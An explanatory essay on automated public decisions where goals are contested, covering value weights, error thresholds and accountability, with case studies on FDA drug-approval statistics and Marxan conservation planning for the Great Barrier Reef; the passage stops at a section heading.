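# Automated decision-making where goals and success criteria are contested

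## Public decisions without an agreed measure of success

Automated decision-making in government is the use of computer systems to make decisions that officials would otherwise make, or to help officials make them. Some of these systems apply a formula that a committee wrote. Others learn from records of past cases to predict outcomes in new ones. A newer group uses large language models, which are AI systems trained on text that produce text such as summaries or answers. Public bodies use these tools when they decide which drugs to approve, which land to protect, who receives a donated kidney, whose welfare application to investigate and who gets asylum.

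Anyone who builds or judges an automated decision system needs a success criterion, a test of whether a decision or the system behind it has worked. For a chess program, an easy test is whether it wins. Public decisions often lack an agreed criterion because their goals are contested, meaning that informed people disagree about the aim even when they agree on the facts. For example, two doctors with the same test results may disagree about whether a kidney should go to the patient who would gain the most years from it or to the one who has waited longest.

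### What more data can settle

People who argue over a public decision may disagree about facts, such as how long a patient will live with a new kidney. They may disagree about weight, meaning how much each shared aim should count against the others. Or they may disagree about scope, meaning which aims or people count at all, such as whether conservation planners owe anything to the farmers on the land.

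Evidence helps most directly with disagreements about facts. A follow-up study can show how long transplants last, and a doctor who predicted otherwise should reconsider. Evidence helps only indirectly with disagreements about weight. It can show how many extra years of life a rule favouring younger patients produces and how many fewer transplants older patients receive, and some people will abandon a position once they see these effects. But no quantity of patient records can establish how many years of waiting should count as much as a year of life. Evidence tends to come too late for disagreements about scope, because somebody has to decide whose outcomes to record before the data are collected.

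Even the answer to a question that looks purely factual can depend on a rule that the facts do not supply. In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) gives the example of the Florida vote in the 2000 US presidential election, where the task was simply to add up votes. The certified margin was 537 votes, but more than 175,000 ballots had gone uncounted because they seemed to carry votes for several candidates or for none. An unofficial recount sponsored by the Miami Herald showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. The courts ended the dispute, and the public broadly accepted the result because it accepted the procedure. Sarewitz thinks environmental disputes are similar but worse, because research gives each side its own set of sound facts. Still, a precise rule for doubtful ballots would have left much less to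 dispute in Florida if people had agreed on it before the vote, when they could not yet see whom it would favour.

Sometimes the parties cannot agree on whether they are arguing about facts, weight or scope. In *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, Rein and Schon (1991) described stubborn controversies, such as those over welfare or nuclear arms, in which each side sees the problem through a "frame" that combines facts, values, theories and interests. One side takes the other's moral objection for a mistake about the numbers. If Rein and Schon are right, it is the analyst who separates facts, weight and scope, and the participants may well reject that division.

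People share many aims. In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John P. Nelson reports a survey of more than 2,000 US citizens by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90 per cent supported freedom of speech, equal access to civil rights and physical safety, among other things. Nelson adds that nobody objects to fairness as an ideal, but that people argue fiercely once they have to say which arrangements are fair. This suggests that much of the conflict is over how much weight to give each aim and what a shared word requires in a particular case.

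### Wicked problems and missing scales

Rittel and Webber (1973) argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail, because science developed to deal with "tame" problems and policy problems are "wicked". Finding checkmate in five moves is tame because both the task and the point at which it is solved are clear. A wicked problem has no definitive description. Officials who see homelessness as a shortage of flats are, in effect, working on a different problem from officials who see it as a shortage of psychiatric care. A society with many values also has no undisputed public good or objective definition of equity by which to judge a policy right or wrong. The argument is too sweeping as a verdict on science in government, since some parts of a wicked problem can be fairly tame, such as predicting whether a transplant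 will last. The danger for automation is that people will mistake success at the tame task for success at the wicked problem.

*Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang 2013) recommends calling two values incommensurable if no common unit measures both. A government considering new workplace safety standards, for example, must weigh lives against the price of equipment. If the two share no unit, cost–benefit analysis cannot measure them accurately in money. People can still rank one option above another without being able to say by how much. Philosophers dispute whether even ranking sometimes fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which reserves the word "incommensurable" for cases where ranking fails, recounts Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they do not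 seem equal either, because then a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it does not appear to be. Critics reply that "better" is vague, or that we know too little about the two lives.

An algorithm that trades safety against cost needs a numerical weight even when there is no agreed way to compare them. Chang notes that Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, hinted that a stipulated unit might do well enough for practical purposes. A weight in a public algorithm is best understood as this kind of convention, which somebody adopted and could have set differently. In *Hard choices in artificial intelligence*, Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz (2021) distinguish normative uncertainty, where a system could in principle learn what people want, from normative indeterminacy, where there is no prior standard or consensus to learn. Training a model on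 past decisions will produce a weight in either case, but under indeterminacy it is only the weight that past officials happened to apply.

### Where value judgements enter a system

In *Bridging the gap* (2024), Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues use the example of a public employment office deciding which job seekers get a place in a job programme. The designers first need an objective function, the quantity that the algorithm should maximise or minimise. They could aim for the largest total gain in employment, or give places to the people most at risk of staying out of work. These aims can favour different people, because those most at risk are not always those the programme helps most.

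Whichever they choose, they will measure it through a proxy that stands in for what people care about. "Employed after a year" stands in for a decent and lasting job, but a client who is working just three weeks of night shifts at the one-year mark also counts as a success. Decisions based on a proxy can also distort the data used for later decisions. In predictive policing, as Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues explain, arrests stand in for crime. The police send more officers to districts that the model classes as high-risk, the officers make more arrests there whatever the true crime rate, and the new arrests go back into the training data. The choice of data also matters because groups that are hard to reach appear too rarely in the records. And if an office used to offer a course only to some clients, its records show little about how the course would affect the rest.

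When a system has several aims, its designers combine them using weights, which set how much each aim counts relative to the others. Groups of people can also be given weights, and *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares that approach with a strict ranking. If ten people in high need and ten in moderate need apply for ten places in a shelter, a strict ranking gives every place to the high-need group. If the groups instead have weights of 60 and 40 per cent, a high-need applicant has a 0.6 chance of a place and a moderate-need applicant has a 0.4 chance. With only five places, the chances are 0.5 and 0 under the ranking, and 0.3 and 0.2 under the weights. Moon and Guha prove that, under a ranking, the ratio between the chances of different social groups can grow without limit as places become scarcer, even though everyone within a category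 of need has the same chance. Their model is deliberately simple, and it does not show that ranking is a mistake, because someone who believes that the worst off should come first will want that result.

The last choice is the threshold, the score or strength of evidence at which a decision changes from no to yes. In a hypothetical case, ten people apply for an emergency grant, a model gives each a score out of 100, and we know who is eligible.

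| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 95 | 90 | 85 | 75 | 70 | 60 | 55 | 45 | 30 | 10 |
| Eligible | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |

The office can pay everyone who scores at least 65 or everyone who scores at least 40. With the cut-off at 65, it pays A to E and makes two errors. Paying D is a false positive (a yes that should have been a no), and refusing H is a false negative (a no that should have been a yes). With the cut-off at 40, it pays A to H and makes three errors, all false positives (D, F and G). If every error counts the same, 65 is the better cut-off.

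If turning away an eligible person is five times as bad as paying an ineligible one, the cut-off at 65 has a weighted error total of 1 + 5 = 6, while the cut-off at 40 still has a total of 3, so the lower cut-off is better. More generally, if a false negative counts *k* times as much as a false positive, the totals are 1 + *k* and 3, and the lower cut-off is better when *k* is above 2. A charity that sets *k* at 5 and one that sets it at 50 would therefore both choose the lower cut-off, while a treasury official who sets it at 1 would choose the higher one.

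This follows from a general rule for scores that are accurate probabilities. If a wrongful refusal counts *k* times as much as a wrongful payment, and an applicant has probability *p* of being eligible, refusing has an expected loss of *k* × *p* and paying has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Paying has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is one half when the errors count equally and one sixth when *k* is five.

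A better model would help. If it had given H a score of 68, the cut-off at 65 would have produced one false positive against three for the alternative, and would have been the better choice whatever the value of *k*. Good prediction can therefore reduce the need to argue about values. It removes that need only when one cut-off does at least as well on both kinds of error, and public bodies rarely have predictions that good. *Returning from the Brink*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes a similar point about scientific evidence: setting the evidentiary threshold for a policy-relevant fact "becomes a value-laden decision".

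### Who decides, who can see and who answers

Systems differ in how much they leave to officials. Under full automation, the output takes effect without anyone's approval. Decision support supplies scores, rankings or text to an official, who then decides. Text preparation is the form of decision support in which a language model writes or condenses what the official reads. People often call an arrangement in which a person must make or approve the decision a "human in the loop", which can imply more control than the person has. For example, an investigator who approves every inquiry but sees only the top hundred names on a ranked list never considers the others. With text preparation, there may be no ranking or threshold to inspect. Omitting a rare side effect from a summary reduces its weight to zero, but no number records the change.

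Whether anyone notices depends on the visibility of consequences, meaning how far those affected, officials and the public can find out what a decision did and to whom. The table in the grant example had a row showing who was actually eligible, but a real office has no such row. It may never learn that H was eligible, because H went away. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, want regulators to look at a system's "error profile", the way its errors fall across groups and types of outcome. Agencies and firms often defend secrecy by arguing that applicants would game the system or competitors would copy it, but Cofone and Strandburg reply that publishing error rates carries neither risk. They apply this argument to predictive models, language models and systems that act on their own. The argument assumes that people can recognise an error. Where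 the goal is contested, one side's false positive may be the other side's correct decision, so an error profile needs to be accompanied by a stated success criterion.

Accountability also requires more than visibility. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is an official or organisation with a duty to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, court, audit office or journalist, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from bad publicity to a fine or a minister's resignation. An agency that publishes its source code is transparent, but by this definition it has not given an account until a particular body can question it and it may face consequences. Consultation does not qualify either, because accountability comes after a decision. Since the actor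 must be a person or an organisation, an algorithm cannot fill the role, and it can be difficult to establish who does.

A forum can question why a false negative counts five times as much as a false positive only if that weighting is written down. The six cases are therefore ordered from systems with a written objective to systems without one. The first is drug approval, which has a threshold of evidence. Next are the formulas that select places for conservation and rank patients for kidneys, and then a welfare model in Amsterdam, where definitions of fairness conflicted. In the last two cases, US drug review and UK asylum decisions, a language model prepares material for officials to read, and no formula defines a good decision.

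## Drug approval: how much evidence is enough

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and that it works. The main evidence comes from randomised trials, in which patients are randomly assigned either the drug or an alternative (a placebo or the existing treatment). Because patients vary, trial results depend partly on chance, so the FDA can approve an ineffective drug (a false positive, or Type I error) or reject an effective one (a false negative, or Type II error).

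Trial designers usually cap the chance that a useless drug passes, then reduce the chance that an effective one fails as far as the budget allows. The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), gives the conventional cap as 2.5 per cent in a one-sided test, which looks only for results in the drug's favour. The company then recruits enough patients to give the trial an 80 or 90 per cent chance of success, known as its power, if the drug has the effect the company hopes for. At 80 per cent power, a drug with that effect has a one in five chance of failing, which is eight times the cap for a useless drug passing.

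The share of drugs passing trials that are ineffective can exceed the 2.5 per cent cap, because it also depends on what proportion of the drugs companies test are effective. In trials with 80 per cent power, about 3 per cent of the drugs that pass are ineffective if half of those tested work, and about 22 per cent if only one in ten works.

### Putting a cost on each error

The same cap applies to mild diseases and fatal ones. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that the cap came to medicine from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than rejecting an effective cancer drug. The FDA has programmes that speed up the review of drugs for serious diseases, but their published descriptions include no change in the statistical threshold. Montazerhodjat and Lo proposed using Bayesian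 decision analysis to set the threshold for each disease. They look for the trial size and threshold that minimise expected harm to patients, which they call "cost".

The model assumes that a drug either has side effects and no benefit or improves patients' outcomes by a fixed amount δ, with each possibility equally likely. Approving an ineffective drug causes a loss of *c*₁ for each of the *N* patients with the disease, and rejecting an effective one causes a loss of *c*₂ for each of them. The trial itself can also cause losses. With *n* patients in each arm, an ineffective drug harms the *n* who take it, and if the drug is effective, each extra patient recruited delays it for everybody.

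| | FDA rejects | FDA approves | Cost of running the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug is ineffective | 0 | *N* × *c*₁ | *n* × *c*₁ |
| Drug is effective | *N* × *c*₂ | 0 | 0.00004 × *n* × *N* × *c*₂ |

To estimate *c*₂, Montazerhodjat and Lo used US figures for 2010 on the burden of disease:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) / (deaths + prevalence)

Prevalence is the number of people who have the disease. Years lived with disability are the number of people with each condition multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, and the terminal phase of cancer without medication 0.519. The formula gives pancreatic cancer a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. Applied to the adverse effects of medical treatment, it gives 0.07, which the model uses as *c*₁ for every drug. For pancreatic cancer,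 missing an effective drug therefore counts about ten times as much as approving a useless one, and for prostate cancer about 0.7 times as much.

The threshold follows from these costs. A trial's result can be summed up in one number, *Z*, which is the difference between the average outcomes in the two arms, scaled so that chance variation has a standard deviation of 1. If the drug does not work, *Z* is centred on 0. If it does, *Z* is centred on μ = δ√(*n*/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of individual patients' outcomes. The FDA approves the drug if *Z* exceeds a critical value λ. Raising λ slightly prevents some false positives and causes some false negatives, and at the best λ the two changes cancel:

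*c*₁ φ(λ) = *c*₂ φ(λ − μ)

Here φ is the height of the normal curve. *N* drops out because both errors affect the same population, and the costs of running the trial drop out because they do not depend on λ. Since φ(*x*) is proportional to e^(−*x*²/2), taking logarithms gives

ln *c*₁ − λ²/2 = ln *c*₂ − (λ − μ)²/2

and solving for λ gives

λ = μ/2 − ln(*c*₂/*c*₁)/μ

The first term is the midpoint between the two centres, where the bar belongs if the errors are equally bad. The second term lowers the bar if missing a good drug is worse than approving a bad one, and raises it if approving a bad one is worse.

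For pancreatic cancer, the model's recommended trial size is 1,027 patients per arm, assuming a small effect of δ = σ/8. This gives μ = √(1,027/2)/8 ≈ 2.83. The critical value is then μ/2 − ln(0.71/0.07)/μ ≈ 1.42 − 0.82 = 0.60. Montazerhodjat and Lo report 0.587, and the small difference presumably comes from rounding in the costs. The conventional critical value is 1.96. At 0.587, a useless drug has a 27.9 per cent chance of passing.

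This is another form of the 1/(1 + *k*) rule from the emergency-grant example, with *k* = *c*₂/*c*₁. When *k* is about ten, the FDA should approve a pancreatic cancer drug if it has a 9 per cent chance of working after the trial results are taken into account. For prostate cancer the figure is about 58 per cent. Some readers may accept a 27.9 per cent error rate but balk at a 9 per cent chance that the drug works, although both figures describe the same threshold.

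Montazerhodjat and Lo worked out thresholds for 25 leading causes of death in the US, including these:

| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Chance that a useless drug passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2,087 | 2.8% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

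The published version of the paper, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges instead of single figures: 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. It reaches the same conclusion, that 2.5 per cent is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lenient for prostate cancer.

The prostate result is the weaker of the two because it depends on the size of the trial. A conventional trial with 85 per cent power needs only 1,150 patients per arm. With that number and the same costs, the formula gives a best error rate for prostate cancer of about 5.4 per cent, which makes 2.5 per cent too strict there as well. For pancreatic cancer, a smaller trial hardly changes the result, which is still about 23 per cent.

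### How solid are the costs?

The more serious weakness is in *c*₂. It measures how bad the disease is, but a patient who misses a drug loses only the benefit the drug would have provided. A drug with an effect of one eighth of a standard deviation is unlikely to cure pancreatic cancer. If it removed a tenth of the burden, *c*₂ would be 0.071, almost the same as *c*₁, and the best error rate in the same trial would be about 8 per cent. That is still three times the conventional cap, which supports a more lenient standard, but it is less than half the headline figure. The single value for *c*₁ is also crude, since some drugs are much more toxic than others. Montazerhodjat and Lo accept this and suggest using side-effect data from earlier trials of the same drug.

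The disability weights also raise the question of whose values they express. Montazerhodjat and Lo cite research that found the weights to be stable across countries and social classes, which is some reassurance about how people rank illnesses. But the FDA can't learn from it whether someone with months to live would take a drug that is unlikely to work and has bad side effects, or whether the distress of relatives and the price of a useless drug should count at all. In the terms used earlier, the disability weights help with a disagreement about weight only after someone has settled the scope.

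Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest that a board of patients' representatives, rather than economists, estimate the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one. Carers, doctors, drug executives and policymakers might also join the board, and FDA officials would keep the final decision. Montazerhodjat and Lo expect the members to disagree, because a dying patient may worry less about dangerous side effects than a company that could face lawsuits over them. The board would make this disagreement explicit, but someone would still have to combine the members' estimates.

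Officials may have their own reasons to lean towards caution. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market think tank that welcomed the paper, argues that newspapers can find and name the victims of a bad drug, while people who die because they couldn't get a good one lie in an "invisible graveyard". This account of the pressures on a regulator is plausible, but it gives no reason to prefer any particular value of *c*₂. An official could be biased towards caution and still have the balance about right.

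The model is sensitive to the starting probability too. If the FDA thought a pancreatic cancer drug had a 60 per cent chance of working before the trial, instead of 50 per cent, the best error rate would jump from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. Part of the jump occurs because the best trial size is smaller when the starting probability is higher. With the trial held at 1,027 patients per arm, the error rate would be about 33 per cent. An error rate above 50 per cent also requires a critical value below zero, so the FDA would approve the drug even if the patients who took it did very slightly worse than those who did not. Montazerhodjat and Lo use the 51.2 per cent to argue for drawing on the FDA's knowledge of earlier research, but it is at least as good a reason to ask how the 60 per cent was estimated.

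### The weights in the 2.5 per cent rule

Critics of the method may say that regulators should not be putting numbers on such things. The reply from Montazerhodjat and Lo is that a fixed cap puts numbers on them anyway, and that anyone can calculate them. Suppose a conventional trial is the best possible one, and run the formula backwards:

ln(*c*₂/*c*₁) = μ × (μ/2 − λ)

In a trial with 90 per cent power, λ is 1.96 and μ is 3.24, so the logarithm is about −1.10 and *c*₂/*c*₁ is about one third. The designers have acted as if approving a useless drug were three times as bad as rejecting a good one. Other levels of power give other ratios. The last column shows the disease severity that, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo, would justify the trial.

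| Power | Patients per arm | How many times worse a false positive is | Implied severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,005 | 4.8 | 0.01 |
| 85% | 1,150 | 4.0 | 0.02 |
| 90% | 1,345 | 3.0 | 0.02 |
| 95% | 1,664 | 1.8 | 0.04 |

On these figures, conventional trials suit only fairly harmless diseases. The ratio also changes with the number of patients in the trial. This makes little sense, because recruiting more people does not change what a patient loses when the FDA rejects a good drug.

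I think the reply succeeds against anyone who regards 2.5 per cent as neutral.

The calculation is less reliable for showing which error the rule implies is worse, because it assumes that half of all drugs in trials work. If only one in four works, a trial with 90 per cent power implies that the two errors are equally bad. If one in ten works, the same trial implies that missing a good drug is three times as bad as approving a useless one. People who disagree about how often new drugs work will therefore infer different weights from the same rule.

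### Asking patients

A later study, *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023), replaced the burden-of-disease figures with patients' own choices. In a survey, people with heart failure chose between imaginary devices with different benefits and risks. Their choices show how much extra survival they want in return for a given risk. This deals with the main flaw in the earlier *c*₂, because the loss from a wrongful rejection is now measured by what the device would have provided.

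In the main scenario, an effective device gives an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it works, it raises the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 points. The survey answers imply that approving a useless device is 3.52 times as bad as rejecting a good one. For a trial with 600 patients per arm, the best false-positive rate is 3.2 per cent, with a power of 83.2 per cent.

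These patients minded a false positive much more than a false negative. Their threshold of 3.2 per cent is above the conventional 2.5 per cent because a standard trial with 80 per cent power implicitly gives a false positive even more weight, 4.8 times that of a false negative. Chaudhuri and colleagues take the 3.2 per cent as a sign that patients will bear extra risk to avoid missing a benefit, which is true only relative to the convention.

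Patients also differed widely around this average. For a more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a cardiac device, the best error rate was 9.4 per cent. For risk-averse patients, the best choice in the model was to reject the device without a trial, because even a working one would leave them worse off by their own preferences. The FDA has to make one approval decision for both groups. Arguably it should follow the risk-tolerant group, since risk-averse patients can decline the device, but those patients would then have to decide on weaker evidence.

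The result also depends heavily on the risk assumed for the hypothetical device. If the added risk of complications is 5 points instead of 10, the best error rate is 7.7 per cent, and at 12.5 points it is 1.3 per cent. Device manufacturers, including Abbott, Medtronic and Boston Scientific, helped to fund the study along with the FDA, and several authors worked for those companies. Readers can change the assumptions in the spreadsheet that accompanies the paper.

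### The FDA's draft guidance

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance that allows this kind of reasoning for drugs. It covers Bayesian trials, in which researchers start with a "prior", a statement of how likely various effects are before the trial, and combine it with the results to get a "posterior". A typical success criterion is Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*, where *d* is the size of the drug's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as beneficial, and *c* is the required probability.

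The FDA describes three ways to set these numbers. A company can choose them so that the trial still meets the 2.5 per cent cap. It can interpret the posterior directly and argue, for example, that a 0.02 probability that the drug is ineffective is small enough in the circumstances. Or it can weigh benefits against risks, possibly with a loss function that quantifies the consequences of approving an ineffective drug and of not approving an effective one. The company would then choose the success criterion with the lowest expected loss, as in Montazerhodjat and Lo's model. The guidance also allows for the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments.

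The FDA no longer insists on the error cap when a trial uses an informative prior, meaning one based on substantial earlier evidence. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (JAMA, March 2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek called this a major break with the past. The cap applies to the case where the drug has no effect, so it means less when earlier trials already suggest that the drug has an effect.

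The FDA has so far only outlined the loss-function option. Witold Więcek (2026) welcomed it in a blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, but noted that it takes up a single paragraph and found it hard to imagine anyone building a trial on that alone. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, asked the FDA to specify when companies must keep to the cap and when decision-theoretic criteria are appropriate, according to Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*.

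Agreeing on the numbers will probably be harder than using them. Viele (2026), in *Guide to the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance 2026*, written for a consultancy that designs Bayesian trials, calls the guidance vague on how a company and the FDA should reach agreement. Two companies with similar drugs should face similar demands, but reviewers have different beliefs, and a new reviewer may not share the previous reviewer's. AWARD-5, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide, provides some precedent because it used a formula that combined efficacy, safety and weight loss.

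The FDA already has trouble being consistent without loss functions. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications, which found that the agency did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning and approved some drugs on a second review because officials had reinterpreted the old evidence. Written loss functions would make such changes of mind easier to spot.

The guidance is not binding, and the FDA marked the January text "not for implementation". It was still a draft in June 2026, when the Clinical Leader newsletter ran *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026), and no final version seems to have followed.

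### Aducanumab and the meaning of benefit

All of these methods need a measure of whether the drug works. The heart-failure study used death and hospital admission, which nearly everyone agrees are important. Other trials use a surrogate endpoint, such as a blood test or scan, that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Surrogates can produce results years earlier. Under its accelerated approval programme, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm that benefit.

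Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug made by Biogen, removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. When it analysed fuller data, it found that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined slightly more slowly than those on placebo, while the other trial showed no benefit. Brain scans showed that the drug removed plaque in both trials. In November 2020 the FDA's outside advisers judged the evidence of benefit to patients insufficient, but in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval with amyloid as the surrogate. As Chaudhuri and colleagues note, patient groups had campaigned for the drug, and the FDA had approved no new treatment for Alzheimer's since 2003.

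In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the trial that was supposed to confirm its benefit.

The decision on aducanumab depended on which measurement to use and how to interpret two conflicting trials, so a different error cap would not have resolved the dispute. Montazerhodjat and Lo's cap for Alzheimer's is 5.1 per cent, which lowers the critical value from 1.96 to 1.64. At either value, the drug passes if judged by plaque, but only one of the two trials passes if judged by patients' decline.

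Part of that disagreement was factual. A decision analyst could have added a probability that clearing amyloid slows the disease, and later trials could have corrected it. Some evidence came from lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, which won full approval in 2023 after a large trial found slower decline. Doctors then argued over whether the difference, about half a point on an 18-point scale, was big enough for patients to notice and worth the risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain. A doctor who thinks it too small to matter would set *c*₂ near zero, and one who values a few more months of independence would set it much higher. Either number can be used in the model, but the FDA would have to decide whose to use.

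## Conservation: which places to protect

A conservation agency has to choose a combination of places, whereas the FDA usually judges each new drug on its own. The value of protecting one site depends on what the other protected sites contain, which planners call complementarity. If two forests shelter the same ten species of frog, an agency may do better to protect one of them and a third forest with fewer species, one of which is not found in the other two.

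In a tutorial on planning software, the Benioff Ocean Initiative distinguishes two versions of the problem. Planners can set a target for every species and look for the cheapest sites that meet all the targets, or they can set a budget and look for the sites that cover the most species. Here is a small case of the fixed-budget version, with 6 to spend:

| Site | Cost | Species present |
|---|---|---|
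| A | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 3 | 3, 4 |
| C | 2 | 5 |

A and B together cost 7, so the agency can't afford both. A and C cost 6 and hold four species, while B and C cost 5 and hold three. If every species counts once, the agency should protect A and C. But suppose species 4 lives nowhere else and the planners count it ten times. A and C still score 4, but B and C now score 1 + 10 + 1 = 12, so the agency should protect B and C instead. The same is true for any weight above 2.

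Anyone can check three sites by hand. A region with 100 sites has about 10³⁰ possible combinations, which is why planners use software.

### How Marxan scores a plan

The best-known program is Marxan, which grew out of Ian Ball's doctoral work at the University of Adelaide. It addresses the fixed-target version of the problem. Planners divide a region into sites and set a target for each "feature", such as 30 per cent of every habitat. The program then looks for a selection with a low score. In the notation of Marxan Solutions' *Marxan User Manual 2021* (2021), slightly simplified, the score is

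Σ *x*ᵢ*c*ᵢ + *b* ΣΣ *x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ₕ)*v*ᵢₕ + Σ *F*ⱼ*R*ⱼ(*s*ⱼ/*T*ⱼ)

The first sum is the cost of the selected sites, where *x*ᵢ is 1 if site *i* is in the plan and 0 otherwise, and *c*ᵢ is the site's cost. The second adds up the borders *v*ᵢₕ between selected sites and unselected neighbours, so a scattered plan scores worse than a compact one. The third adds a penalty for each feature that falls short of its target. *T*ⱼ is the target for feature *j*, *s*ⱼ is the shortfall, *R*ⱼ is the estimated cost of meeting the target, and *F*ⱼ is a penalty factor.

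| Term | Who sets it |
|---|---|
| Site cost | Planners decide what counts as a cost, such as the price of land, the expense of managing it or the income that users lose |
| Boundary penalty | The map supplies the border lengths, and planners choose the multiplier *b* |
| Penalty for missed targets | Planners choose the targets and the penalty factors, often on scientists' advice |

The manual gives an example with three species. Each site adds 1 to a plan's score, each unit of border adds 1, and each missed species adds 10. One plan protects all three species with three sites and scores 3 + 8 = 11. Another uses two sites but misses a species, and scores 2 + 6 + 10 = 18. The best plan protects all three species with two sites and scores 2 + 6 = 8.

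The owner of a site in the best plan might refuse to sell. With the penalty at 10, Marxan would then choose the plan that scores 11. With the penalty at 2, it would choose the plan that misses a species, because that plan would score only 10. Marxan will miss a target if the penalty is low enough, even though planners may consider the target binding.

Marxan searches for good plans using a method called simulated annealing. It adds and drops sites at random and keeps the changes that improve the score. Early in the search it also keeps some changes that make the score worse, which helps it avoid settling on a mediocre plan. Different runs produce different plans, so planners can see which sites recur. The Living Oceans Society, a Canadian environmental group, took this approach in British Columbia with about 32,000 sites. Its project manager told the newsletter MPA News that the group ignored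 the supposed best plans and looked for places that appeared repeatedly over hundreds or thousands of runs.

The answers also depend on where biologists have looked. Marxan treats the data as equally thorough everywhere, but people record more species near roads and research stations. Unless planners correct for this, the program will favour well-studied places.

### The Great Barrier Reef

Marxan took its present form during the rezoning of Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, which covers 344,400 square kilometres. In the late 1990s less than 5 per cent of the park was closed to fishing and other extraction. The Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority (GBRMPA) wanted these "no-take" areas to include examples of every kind of habitat, not only coral.

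People set the targets before the software ran. According to GBRMPA's *Report on the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park zoning plan*, experts divided the area into 70 "bioregions" with help from fishers and others. An independent scientific committee then recommended protecting at least 20 per cent of each. The committee described its figures as minimums rather than ideal amounts. Another committee drew up social and economic principles, such as recognising social costs and fitting no-take areas around existing uses. GBRMPA used data on fishing, tourism and recreation to steer closures away from popular grounds.

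Leanne Fernandes, who managed the rezoning, told MPA News that Marxan had to handle 16,000 sites and at least 20 datasets. It gave the planners a solid starting point and exposed gaps in their data. They then added information that was "in people's heads, not in databases", such as the places that mattered to recreational fishers. GBRMPA received more than 31,500 public submissions in two rounds, before and after it published a draft. The second round included about 5,800 maps, according to GBRMPA's *The Representative Areas Programme*.

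Marxan could not have drawn the final map, because the park has eight types of zone and the program could only separate no-take areas from everything else. It also couldn't directly apply even a simple rule about the minimum size of a reserve. PANORAMA's *Use and limitations of decision support systems/tools*, a page on a website of conservation case studies, says the program's main benefit was measuring how well each option met the planning objectives. The environment minister put the finished plan before Parliament in December 2003, and neither house moved to reject it. It took effect in July 2004, with no-take areas covering more than 33 per cent of the park.

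People disagree about whether the rezoning worked. McIntosh, in *Barriers to the evaluation of systematic conservation plans*, interviewed senior people from government, science, industry and environmental groups. One politician considered the plan effective because Parliament had approved it, and asked, "What other determinate is there of effectiveness?" Others pointed to the health of the reef. Ecologists have found clear benefits for the fish and sharks that people catch, but nobody has evaluated the whole programme, including its social effects. A former GBRMPA employee and a fishing lobbyist both regretted that the authority had not set up baseline monitoring.

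Many commercial fishers were still angry about their lost grounds and livelihoods. The government paid about A$250 million in compensation, twenty times the original forecast, partly because an election was approaching. An industry representative told McIntosh that GBRMPA had listened more to recreational fishers. If that is right, recreational fishers had more influence over the plan than commercial fishers, even though the databases included detailed commercial catch records and were missing recreational fishers' favourite places.

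### How CAPTAIN learns

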